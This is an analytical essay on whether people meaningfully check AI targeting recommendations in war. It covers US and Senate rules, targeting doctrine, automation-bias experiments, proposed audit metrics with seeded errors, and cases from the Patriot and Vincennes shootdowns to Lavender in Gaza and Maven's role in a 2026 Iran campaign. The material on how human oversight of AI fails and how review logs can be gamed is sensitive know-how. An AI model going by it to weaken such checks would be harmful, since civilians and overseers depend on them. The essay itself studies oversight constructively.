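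The Senate committee's version includes an amendment from Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* quotes the amendment's two main requirements. The Pentagon would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", and systems would have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

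Much of this wording comes from the directive, with one important change. The Senate text would require the Pentagon to ensure that people *exercise* judgment, whereas the directive requires designers to build weapons that *allow* it. Suppose a targeting screen has a button that opens the original drone video, and nobody has pressed it for a month. The design still allows judgment, but an inspector with the screen's usage log could make a good case that the Pentagon had failed to ensure that people exercised it.

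A commander who approves a strike without reviewing it can still bear "ultimate human responsibility" for it, just as a captain who is asleep when the ship runs aground is responsible for the accident. A signature would therefore satisfy this part of the amendment, but the fail-safe role that Amoroso and colleagues want a person to play would require more than a signature.

Kelly's supporters have a reason to want even familiar words in a statute. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Tbilisi, told a reporter whose article appeared in Small Wars Journal (2026) that Pentagon directives can be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without Congress. Kelly's amendment would stop the Pentagon from deleting the phrase, but officials would still choose what counts as appropriate. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) therefore seem to overstate its effect when they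 write, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that it would effectively override the president's June memorandum.

Neither provision appears to have become law. The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 in June, with Kelly voting against the whole bill because of its cost and the administration's lack of transparency. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 14 July, a Senate motion to move towards debate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in mid-October, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's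 *Defense, 2027* used the same Senate bill number a month later. Negotiators usually merge the two versions, so either provision could change or disappear. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged them in October to keep robust limits in the final act.

### What targeting doctrine adds

Targeting doctrine applies to a staff's work whatever software they use, so applying it doesn't require deciding what counts as a weapon. The doctrine separates two checks. Vetting checks whether the intelligence about a target is accurate. Validation then checks that an attack would be lawful and fit the commander's guidance. An officer who validates a target that nobody has vetted may apply the law correctly to the wrong object. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the procedures in a 230-page manual, which Aftergood (2016) described in *Joint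 Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*. The manual warns in bold type that carelessness at this stage can damage the country's strategic position.

Doctrine does not state how probable an identification must be to count as positive. American rules of engagement in Iraq in 2003 required "reasonable certainty" that a target was a legitimate military one. Even an accurate detector may not provide this certainty when targets are rare, because most of what it flags may be something else. For example, if ten of the 2,000 vehicles in a district are missile launchers, a detector that flags 95 percent of launchers and 1 percent of other vehicles will flag nine or ten launchers and about twenty other vehicles. Only about one in three flagged vehicles will be a launcher. The staff need other evidence before they can be reasonably certain, and they need more of it where launchers are rarer.

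For civilian harm, a 2009 version of the Joint Chiefs' instruction on collateral damage has the staff work through five questions:

1. Can they positively identify the object they want to attack?
2. Are there civilians or protected sites within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon or method reduce the harm?
4. If not, how many civilians do they expect to kill or injure?
5. Is that excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a more senior commander need to decide?

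Software can do much of the work of answering the third and fourth questions, and can check a map for the second. The law gives no formula for the fifth, which depends on the answers to all the others. If the map leaves out a clinic, a lawyer may weigh the harm carefully but use the wrong number.

This process leaves more evidence than the directive does, since a target has a file, a harm estimate and a named approver. An inspector could find a strike that had no estimate or whose approver lacked the required rank. It would be harder to tell from the file whether anyone had read it.

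The April 2026 edition of joint doctrine may leave less of this evidence. Amoussou, relaying Bloomberg's report, writes that a person starts each action under the older procedures, whereas the new text envisages AI starting some steps while a person supervises. An analyst's request for a second satellite pass is a small piece of evidence that the analyst was thinking about the target, but if software orders the pass, the record may show only that no one objected. The Pentagon has not published the new edition, but the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) reports that the service's own targeting doctrine has adopted updates from the joint text, including 50 revised definitions, and added requirements on reducing civilian harm.

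### International commitments

In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which dozens of other states have endorsed. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Of the rules discussed here, only this one names automation bias. But the declaration isn't binding, and attendance records would show only whether a state had run the training. To learn whether the training had reduced the bias, someone would have to test the same officers before and after it.

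Government experts have spent years negotiating over autonomous weapons at the United Nations, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their 2025 draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over such weapons. It does not cover software that makes recommendations for a person to approve. The draft is not a treaty, so a state cannot yet breach it. If states did adopt it, evidence of compliance would be mostly in their weapons reviews and records of use, which they rarely publish.

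The negotiators' phrase is one of many in use. Just Security, an American legal journal, lists "meaningful human control", "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment" among the terms in circulation. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the American, British and NATO formulas, notes that formal doctrine does not yet include procedures that units could follow, and offers five drafts of its own. Even if diplomats agreed on an adjective, a targeting cell would still not know how long to examine an image.

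The newest commitment is the weakest. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this, and China's account referred more generally to keeping AI under human control. By contrast, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House published the wording. The Shenzhen understanding may still be useful because it gives diplomats on both sides something to build on. But an officer who presses a key every nine seconds would meet its standard, and without an agreed text neither government could show that the other had violated it.

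### Four conditions that someone could check

The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is easier to test if one asks what an officer needs in order to judge a recommendation. The Lieber Institute's trio of understanding, intervening and overriding suggests four conditions: information about the target, time to consider it, the competence to recognise a mistake, and the power to refuse.

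The directive already has provisions relevant to three of these: data sources that people can audit, trained operators who know a system's limits, and clear ways to switch functions off. It has none for time, which critics raised at a Washington hearing in September that Oliverio (2026) covered in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

| Condition | What the officer must have | Record to keep | Sign of failure |
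|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The original evidence, its age, and the options the software rejected | Which items someone opened before approval | Officers approve strikes from the summary alone |
| Time | Long enough to go through that evidence | Review time for each recommendation | Approvals faster than anyone could read the file |
| Competence | Recent practice in spotting this system's mistakes | Results on cases with known answers | Officers pass the course but miss the errors |
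| Power to refuse | A way to say no without penalty, and an alternative | Refusals, their reasons and what superiors did next | Superiors routinely reverse refusals, or refusing takes far more paperwork |

A command could work out the time condition from how long the evidence takes to review. Suppose the file on the launcher contains a 40-second drone clip, a report that takes a minute to read and a map that takes 80 seconds to check, for a total of three minutes. If the log shows approval after 25 seconds, the officer did not review the whole file. The officer would need only 100 seconds if a colleague had already checked the map, so the log has to record the time spent by everyone who worked on the target. Taking three minutes proves little by itself, because the officer may have spent the time on something else.

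Willingness to refuse is harder to measure, because an officer who never rejects a recommendation may be timid, or the software may never have been wrong. It helps to compare the effort needed to refuse with the effort needed to approve. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation to a general, officers are under pressure to approve, and an inspector can see this before anyone has fired a weapon.

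All four conditions have to hold for the same decision, and separate averages can hide how often they do. Suppose a report on 100 strikes shows that each condition held in 90 of them. If the failures all fell on the same ten strikes, 90 decisions met all four conditions. If the failures never overlapped, only 60 did. If the failures were independent, the expected number is about 66 (0.9⁴ = 0.656). The command therefore needs a record of which conditions held for each strike.

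The standard can vary from war to war. A commander could ask for three minutes of review for a strike on a moving launcher and three days for one on a bridge, as long as somebody writes the figures down before the operation starts. If the commander later cuts three minutes to thirty seconds, there is then a record of who made the change and when. That would make it harder for a force to slide into weak supervision without deciding to, as Bode argues happened in air defence.

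Many officers and lawyers would object that judgment can't be measured this way. A good officer notices that a street is too quiet, or remembers that an informant has a grudge, and no log records that. Dorsey's worry about computed estimates of civilian harm applies here too, since satisfactory scores could displace the thinking they were supposed to protect. People also adapt to targets. If tired staff must spend at least three minutes on each review, some will open the file, wait and click without considering it.

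Much of this is right, so the four conditions cannot be used to score how well someone judged. They can still show that judgment was missing. We don't need a theory of good surveying to know that a surveyor who spent two minutes in a house did not inspect the roof. Gaming is a more serious problem, and a time log alone cannot solve it, because an officer can let the time pass without reviewing the case. Seeded errors help because such an officer will miss them, but staff must not be able to recognise the planted cases.

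The fifth question in the collateral damage instruction accounts for most of what cannot be measured. Two careful officers with the same evidence, enough time and full authority to refuse may disagree about whether striking a launcher is worth the risk to a family next door. The records would show that both were in a position to decide, but other officers and lawyers would have to go through the case again to judge whether either decided well.

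## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

An officer can spend the full three minutes on a file and still approve the wrong truck. Researchers can measure how often this happens only if they know the right answer in advance, which is rare in war but easy to arrange in an experiment. Only a few experiments have tested military tasks, and they don't all measure the same thing.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

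In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Each person practised on five pictures with feedback, then judged ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds. After most answers, a teammate gave an opinion and the person could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI program or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

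People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with how much they knew about it. It was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a modest amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. But the sample included few real experts, as only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly.

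Someone who changes a wrong answer after good advice has used the program well, so the curve shows how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them.

A second study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of rounds and the civilians in 9.0 percent. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers put the figures at 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

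The adjusted error rates are about double the unadjusted ones almost entirely because they are calculated over fewer rounds. The lower figures are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. The higher figures are shares of only the rounds with wrong advice, which made up about half.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
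| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice, if that was half | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Adjusted estimate for rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The higher figures are the useful ones for assessing automation bias, because they estimate how often people follow the machine when it is wrong.

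We can learn little from the study about how common algorithm aversion is. Cadets were recorded as rejecting correct advice in 44.4 percent of all the easy rounds, and civilians in 45.1 percent. For the cadets, that is 229 of the roughly 258 rounds in which the AI was right, or almost nine in ten. Such a high rate is hard to believe. More likely, Kahn and colleagues counted every failure to switch as a rejection, even when the cadet already had the right answer. There would have been many such cases, since the cadets had scored 77 percent in practice.

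The same way of counting probably hides some errors. If a cadet's first answer was wrong and the AI agreed with it, the cadet had no reason to switch, and the round didn't count as automation bias. If the cadets' first answers were as good as in the practice rounds, they would have started with the wrong answer in about 59 of the 258 rounds with wrong advice and switched to it in 20 more. They would then have finished wrong in about three rounds out of ten, far more than the 8 percent counted as automation bias. This estimate is rough, and the true share could be higher because the practice rounds had no time limit.

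### Why the cadets did better

Kahn's argument for keeping trained people in charge depends on training helping them catch errors, and here the people with military training were misled less than half as often as the civilians. That is evidence for her view, but West Point selects its students, and more of these cadets than civilians had studied science or engineering. Only 236 of the 529 invited cadets took part, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove training made the difference. A better test would give the same cadets the task before and after a course.

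The civilians were also bad at the task, getting 52 percent of the practice pictures right when guessing would get about 50. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to follow a program that has supposedly passed extensive tests, so it seems unfair to call that a bias. But the gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, so difficulty identifying aircraft probably isn't the whole explanation.

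Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to whether the adviser, human or AI, had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when it was described as extensively tested, against 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. For civilians the two figures were almost the same. The label carried no information in this experiment, because the researchers had made the "tested" advisers wrong as often as the others, but cadets had no way of knowing this. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as the sort of justified confidence that West Point tries to teach. It would be justified in a well-run army, where officers could rely on the testing behind a certificate.

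### What twelve minutes cannot show

These experiments probably overstate how well people catch the machine's mistakes, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice and so had something to compare it with. An analyst using Maven first sees the image with a yellow box already drawn around a truck. A headquarters could copy the experiments by hiding the box until the analyst has looked at the image, but it would lose much of the time the software saves.

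The aircraft study tested only one kind of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people notice something the machine fails to flag, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Overlooking what the machine does not flag may be the more important failure in targeting. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes an AI highlighting one building on a screen while aircraft have minutes of fuel left. The commander may judge that building carefully but never consider the others.

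The cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes and earned 0.1 percent of their course points for taking part. None had worked a long shift or had a commander pressing them to finish. Real stakes might make people more careful than the cadets were, but fatigue and pressure from superiors would probably make them less careful. An organisation can also cause the error without any bias in its officers. Kahn and colleagues point out that its procedures might require staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants.

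Finally, the AI was wrong half the time, and no army would knowingly buy such a system. But a better program might not make the whole problem smaller. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera on this point. People made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate program than with one whose accuracy varied, presumably because they had stopped expecting mistakes.

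More accurate software can leave a headquarters better off even if its reviewers relax, but more exposed if the software's accuracy falls. Suppose, as an invented example, that an old program gets 100 of every 1,000 nominations wrong. Its wary reviewers catch 60 of these, so 40 get through. A new program gets only 20 wrong, and its more relaxed reviewers catch 4, so 16 get through. Then the enemy changes its camouflage, and the new program also gets 100 wrong. If its reviewers still catch one in five, 80 get through, twice as many as under the old program. The headquarters has become dependent in the sense that matters for silent errors, even though its record before the camouflage changed would have looked excellent.

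### Officers who say they distrust AI

The largest experiment on serving personnel appears to contradict the fear of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a purpose-built replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed, Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The researchers found no automation bias, though he stresses that this is one study with clear limits.

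These results are a good reason not to assume that soldiers follow whatever advice appears on a screen. They don't compare neatly with the aircraft studies, because the two designs measure different things. Kahn and colleagues knew which advice was wrong and could count how often people followed it. The Israeli study compares two sources of information, and a soldier who is more reluctant to approve any AI-nominated strike will refuse good nominations along with bad ones. That reluctance doesn't show an ability to spot errors. The effect of extra detail is ambiguous for the same reason. It may have helped participants judge the evidence or simply made the machine more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were simplistic or demanded too much thought increased misplaced trust. One reader of the Schneier post also wondered whether the participants were more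 careful because they knew researchers were watching.

American officers also express plenty of caution in surveys. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, showed officers at two war colleges descriptions of imaginary military AI whose features he varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. It was 0.59 for systems that worked entirely alone and 0.68 for those that shared control with people. The sample was small, with nearly 100 usable responses, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. When Lushenko put the same questions to almost 500 trainee officers at civilian universities, they were more willing than the war college officers to work with less accurate AI, particularly if it helped the mission.

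Such caution is not a reliable safeguard. In a related survey, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) found that officers supported some battlefield AI that they did not trust. He suggests that they may feel obliged to accept a style of war they wouldn't have chosen. An officer who expresses scepticism in a questionnaire could therefore still approve every target. Lushenko's surveys measured attitudes and did not test whether officers catch the AI's mistakes.

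### When checking takes longer than a glance

Participants with a guide could check whether an aircraft's wingtip was the right shape. Even in this simple task, Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, where time was shorter or the picture less clear. This means people rely on the machine most when they are least able to check it, though it is sensible to seek help with a hard problem.

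People who use language models often can't fully check the output. Heidy Khlaaf, who has led safety audits of AI systems, argues that people can't be expected to catch every mistake. If a model draws on thousands of data points, she says in the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, a person could not sift through them all to see whether its conclusion was wrong. The Wharton researchers reported a separate problem, "cognitive surrender", in which participants followed a language model even when they knew better. An officer could therefore approve a bad summary because the error was impossible to see, or notice the error and approve the summary anyway. More time would help officers find errors, but it might not stop them from going along with errors they had noticed.

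Khlaaf argues this point without measuring it, and the argument is strongest for a broad assessment drawn from hundreds of reports. If a summary of two pages gives the wrong date, a reader can check it. Someone who is good at finding one kind of error may be poor at finding another, so the aircraft results can't be assumed to apply to military summaries. An experiment on those summaries would have to plant several kinds of error, such as a wrong number, an invented source and a missing caveat.

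### How an approval rate can mislead

One war-college officer told Lushenko that for strike systems with no accountable human, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy". Precision here means the share of the system's nominations that are right. A system at the officer's threshold makes 950 right nominations and 50 wrong ones in every 1,000. A reviewer who approves all of them without looking will be right 95 percent of the time, only because the system is, and will catch none of the 50 errors.

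A reviewer who does examine the machine's nominations should be scored on both the catch rate (the share of wrong nominations the reviewer rejects) and the false rejection rate (the share of correct nominations the reviewer rejects).

Suppose a careful reviewer rejects 30 of the 50 wrong nominations and 38 of the 950 correct ones. The catch rate is 60 percent and the false rejection rate is 4 percent. The table compares this reviewer with three others.

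| Reviewer | Wrong nominations rejected, of 50 | Right nominations rejected, of 950 | Approval rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 95.0% |
| Careful | 30 | 38 | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| Rejects 68 at random | 3 | 65 | 93.2% | 88.8% |
| Equally skilled but more suspicious | 40 | 117 | 84.3% | 87.3% |

The careful reviewer makes fewer correct decisions than the one who approves everything without looking, because correct nominations are so common that the careful reviewer's occasional mistaken refusals outnumber the errors caught. A command that promoted reviewers on overall accuracy would therefore promote the wrong person. The approval rate doesn't distinguish the careful reviewer from the random one either, since both approve 93.2 percent of nominations.

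Nor is the catch rate enough by itself. Someone who tossed a coin over each nomination would catch half the errors, and would also reject half the good targets. Psychologists deal with this using a measure from signal-detection theory called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(4%) is about −1.75. The careful reviewer therefore has a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.75) = 2.0. The coin-tosser has a d′ of zero because the two rates are equal.

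In the model behind the formula, every nomination causes the reviewer some doubt. Wrong ones cause more on average, though some bad targets look perfect and some good ones look odd. The reviewer rejects any nomination that causes more doubt than a personal threshold. The distance between the average doubt for right and wrong nominations, d′, measures the reviewer's skill, while the threshold measures caution. The suspicious reviewer in the table has the same d′ as the careful one, 2.0, and differs only in having a lower threshold for rejecting.

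Distinguishing how readily officers accept the machine's recommendations from how well they spot its mistakes helps with the debate over automation bias (trusting the machine too much) and algorithm aversion (trusting it too little). Warning officers about either fault probably changes only how readily they accept recommendations. To catch more mistakes while also rejecting fewer correct recommendations, they have to get better at telling the two apart, which may require better evidence or more practice. A study that reports only how willing people are to approve strikes can't show whether they have improved in this way.

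The best threshold depends on what happens after a target is rejected. The suspicious reviewer catches ten more wrong targets but also rejects 79 more good ones. That is well worth it if a rejected target goes to a colleague for a second look, but the choice is much harder if a rejected missile launcher will fire at a city within the hour.

### Planting errors on purpose

An ordinary log can't supply these rates, because nobody knows which of the approved nominations were wrong. Airport security faced a similar problem, because real bombs in luggage are so rare that a screener could work for a whole career without seeing one. A clean record therefore wouldn't show that the screener could spot a bomb. For many years airports have used software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. Whether the screener flags the picture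 or misses it, a message then reveals the test, and supervisors collect the results over time.

The precedent is encouraging because it works during normal shifts, on bored and tired people who don't know which bag is the test. It also gives them immediate feedback, which targeting staff seldom get from a distant strike. An important difference is that a screener is usually searching for the threat, while a targeting officer is often judging one that software has already found, but the method can cover both jobs. A headquarters would test the officer by planting a nomination it knew to be wrong. It could test for missed alarms by removing the yellow box from an image of a known launcher and seeing whether an analyst still found the launcher.

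Suppose a headquarters plants 60 errors among 6,000 real nominations, and reviewers reject 30 of the errors. The estimated catch rate is 50 percent, but chance could easily have shifted it. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 37 to 63 percent.

That range is wide, but it is still strong evidence against a commander's claim that reviewers catch four errors in five. It would be much less useful for ranking units, since another headquarters with 36 catches out of 60 might be no better. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many seeds. The test is also a very imprecise measure of individual reviewers. If ten reviewers see six seeds each, one who catches three could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent. If all the misses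 involve the same kind of camouflage, the simple interval is too narrow, because the 60 cases aren't independent.

Testers can also use seeded errors to estimate roughly how many real errors the reviewers missed. Suppose the reviewers rejected 40 real nominations that later investigation confirmed were wrong. If they catch half of all errors, there were probably about 80, and they missed about 40. The interval for the catch rate puts the number missed between about 24 and 67. This calculation assumes that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are much easier to spot, the measured catch rate will be too high and the estimate of missed errors far too low.

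To find the false rejection rate, the headquarters would also have to plant correct answers, such as old cases in which later evidence confirmed a launcher. If reviewers rejected 10 of 200 such cases, the rate would be 5 percent. With the 50 percent catch rate, that would give a d′ of about 1.6.

Planting fake targets is dangerous because somebody might attack one. When airports test screeners with on-screen images of fake guns, the worst result of a fault is a delayed passenger. A targeting system would have to withdraw every fake before an approval could reach a crew, and a failure might send an aircraft to attack a farm truck that testers had chosen because it was harmless. Starting with recorded data in exercises would be safer but less realistic, because reviewers who know they are in an exercise may look harder than they would in the middle of the night, weeks into a war.

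## How much checking happens at wartime speed

No military appears to have published the share of AI errors that its personnel caught in any war. The public evidence consists of official inquiries into a few disasters, anonymous accounts from soldiers, and counts of strikes and deaths. It overrepresents failure, because nobody opens an inquiry when an officer rightly rejects a target the system suggested. But it gives some idea of how much time people had to check, and occasionally of how they used it.

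### The Patriot and the Vincennes

On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators had little information from other radars. They had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

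The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that such automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which the Patriots did not face in Iraq. They engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. A crew that trusted every alarm would fire at a friendly aircraft nearly a third of the time.

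The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but sailors at their consoles reported that it was descending towards them and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain had under four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recalls that later investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel. The equipment also contributed, because the ship's large screens did not show altitude and the crew had to read it from smaller displays.

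The sailors would probably have spared the airliner if they had trusted their software more, whereas the Patriot crew would probably have spared the Tornado if they had trusted theirs less. General advice about how far to trust machines is therefore not much use to a crew that can't tell which situation it is in. The Patriot crew needed to check quickly against data from other radars, and the sailors needed to compare two successive altitude readings from their own ship.

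Investigators could establish what went wrong on the Vincennes because the ship's Aegis system had recorded its data on tape. Without the tapes, they would have had to rely on sailors who sincerely but wrongly remembered the aircraft descending.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

No such record is public for Israel's targeting software in Gaza. The two best-known systems are the Gospel, which recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender, which rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its software produced 100 in a day.

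In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine*. The officers said the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army had approved its use after a sample check found it was right about 90 percent of the time. One officer reported spending around 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks.

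At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts. If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people did not belong on the list. Checking the target's sex would catch only the women among them. Doubling the time would have helped only if the officers had used it to check something else.

The Israeli army denied the central claims, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In December 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that officers had originally needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the army cut this to one when the war began. A soldier told the newspaper that some poorly trained troops had attacked people without any confirmation.

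The systems exist, and the army has boasted of how fast they produce targets. The evidence for the 20-second reviews is the testimony of six officers who say they took part. Their testimony deserves some weight, but it can't show how common the practice was. Some of the accounts may not conflict. One unit could have insisted on a human source while another did not, or an officer's 20-second review could have followed an hour of checking by a colleague. In Shereshevsky and colleagues' experiment, Israeli personnel were wary of targets nominated by AI. That isn't strong evidence against the reports either, because the participants had no queue of other targets waiting.

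### Maven's part in the Iran war

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest known case of AI-assisted targeting. Nobody disputes that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but accounts differ on whether they took 38 days to reach 13,000 or, as O'Connor says, one month. The average is about 340 targets a day over 38 days and 430 over one month.

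Maven's contribution is less clear. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, says that the platform supported almost all of 13,500 strikes. "Supported" could mean that software found the target, or only that an officer looked at it on Maven's map. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley in March described mostly functions that come after someone has chosen the target, such as finding the unit best placed to strike it. The Brennan Center cites reports of a larger role, in which AI recommended and ranked hundreds of targets and assessed whether striking them would be legal.

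Accounts of the language model's role differ more sharply. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference may be partly one of wording, since a point of interest can become a target after somebody examines it. Neither report gives a figure for how thoroughly people examined these points of interest.

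American commanders say that people made every final decision. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process of killing and AI that controls it. That distinction is sensible in principle, but no one can tell from a log that records only a human approval whether AI supported or controlled a strike. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review each target is "exceedingly small". He gave no number, but one can work out a rough upper limit.

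### Fourteen minutes per target

An average day of the campaign left ten reviewers on twelve-hour shifts about 21 minutes for each strike. The same sum can be done for the first day:

minutes per target = reviewers on duty × minutes in the period ÷ targets

Ten reviewers on duty throughout the first 24 hours would have had 10 × 1,440 ÷ 1,000, or 14.4, minutes of reviewer time per target. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets, so ten is an assumption. It matches a team of about 20, like the 18th Airborne Corps' cell, working in two shifts and doing nothing but review. The result would change considerably with different staffing or procedures.

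| Assumption, with 1,000 strikes in 24 hours | Minutes per target |
|---|---|
| Ten reviewers always on duty | 14.4 |
| Ten reviewers in all, each working twelve hours | 7.2 |
| Ten always on duty, and they reject one nomination in five | 11.5 |
| Ten always on duty, and two must examine each target separately | 7.2 for each reviewer |
| Forty always on duty | 57.6 |

In fourteen minutes, a reviewer could go through the three-minute file on the missile launcher from the earlier example several times, but would not have time to search for a school that is missing from the file. Reviewers would also have less time than this average during a rush. If half of the 1,000 targets arrived in the first three hours, ten reviewers would have had 3.6 minutes for each of those and 25.2 minutes for each of the rest.

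The main problem with this calculation is that it assumes all the checking took place on the day of the strike. Armed forces prepare many targets long before a war. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military leaders say that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that the United States has compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. People would then have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack.

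Suppose that 800 of the first day's 1,000 targets came from a list prepared in advance, and that ten reviewers were on duty around the clock for the previous two days to check them. They would have had 28,800 minutes, or 36 minutes per target, in addition to whatever analysts had done in earlier years. On the first day, ten reviewers would have had 14,400 minutes for the 200 new targets, or 72 minutes each. Hurried review may therefore have mattered less on the first day than on any other, even though that day's 1,000 targets are the campaign's most famous statistic.

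The simple sum becomes more informative later in a war, as commanders run out of prepared targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Washington in July that the list of Iranian targets was mostly exhausted, according to Axios's sources, cited by O'Connor. After that, new targets would have made up more of the work. The Pentagon would need to publish daily counts of new and prepared targets before outsiders could say how long people had for each.

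Long preparation can also give false confidence, because ten hours spent carefully checking a target in 2012 are of little use if a school opens in the building in 2015.

### The school at Minab

A Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, on the first morning of the war, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. The building had belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and puts the death toll between 157 and 168.

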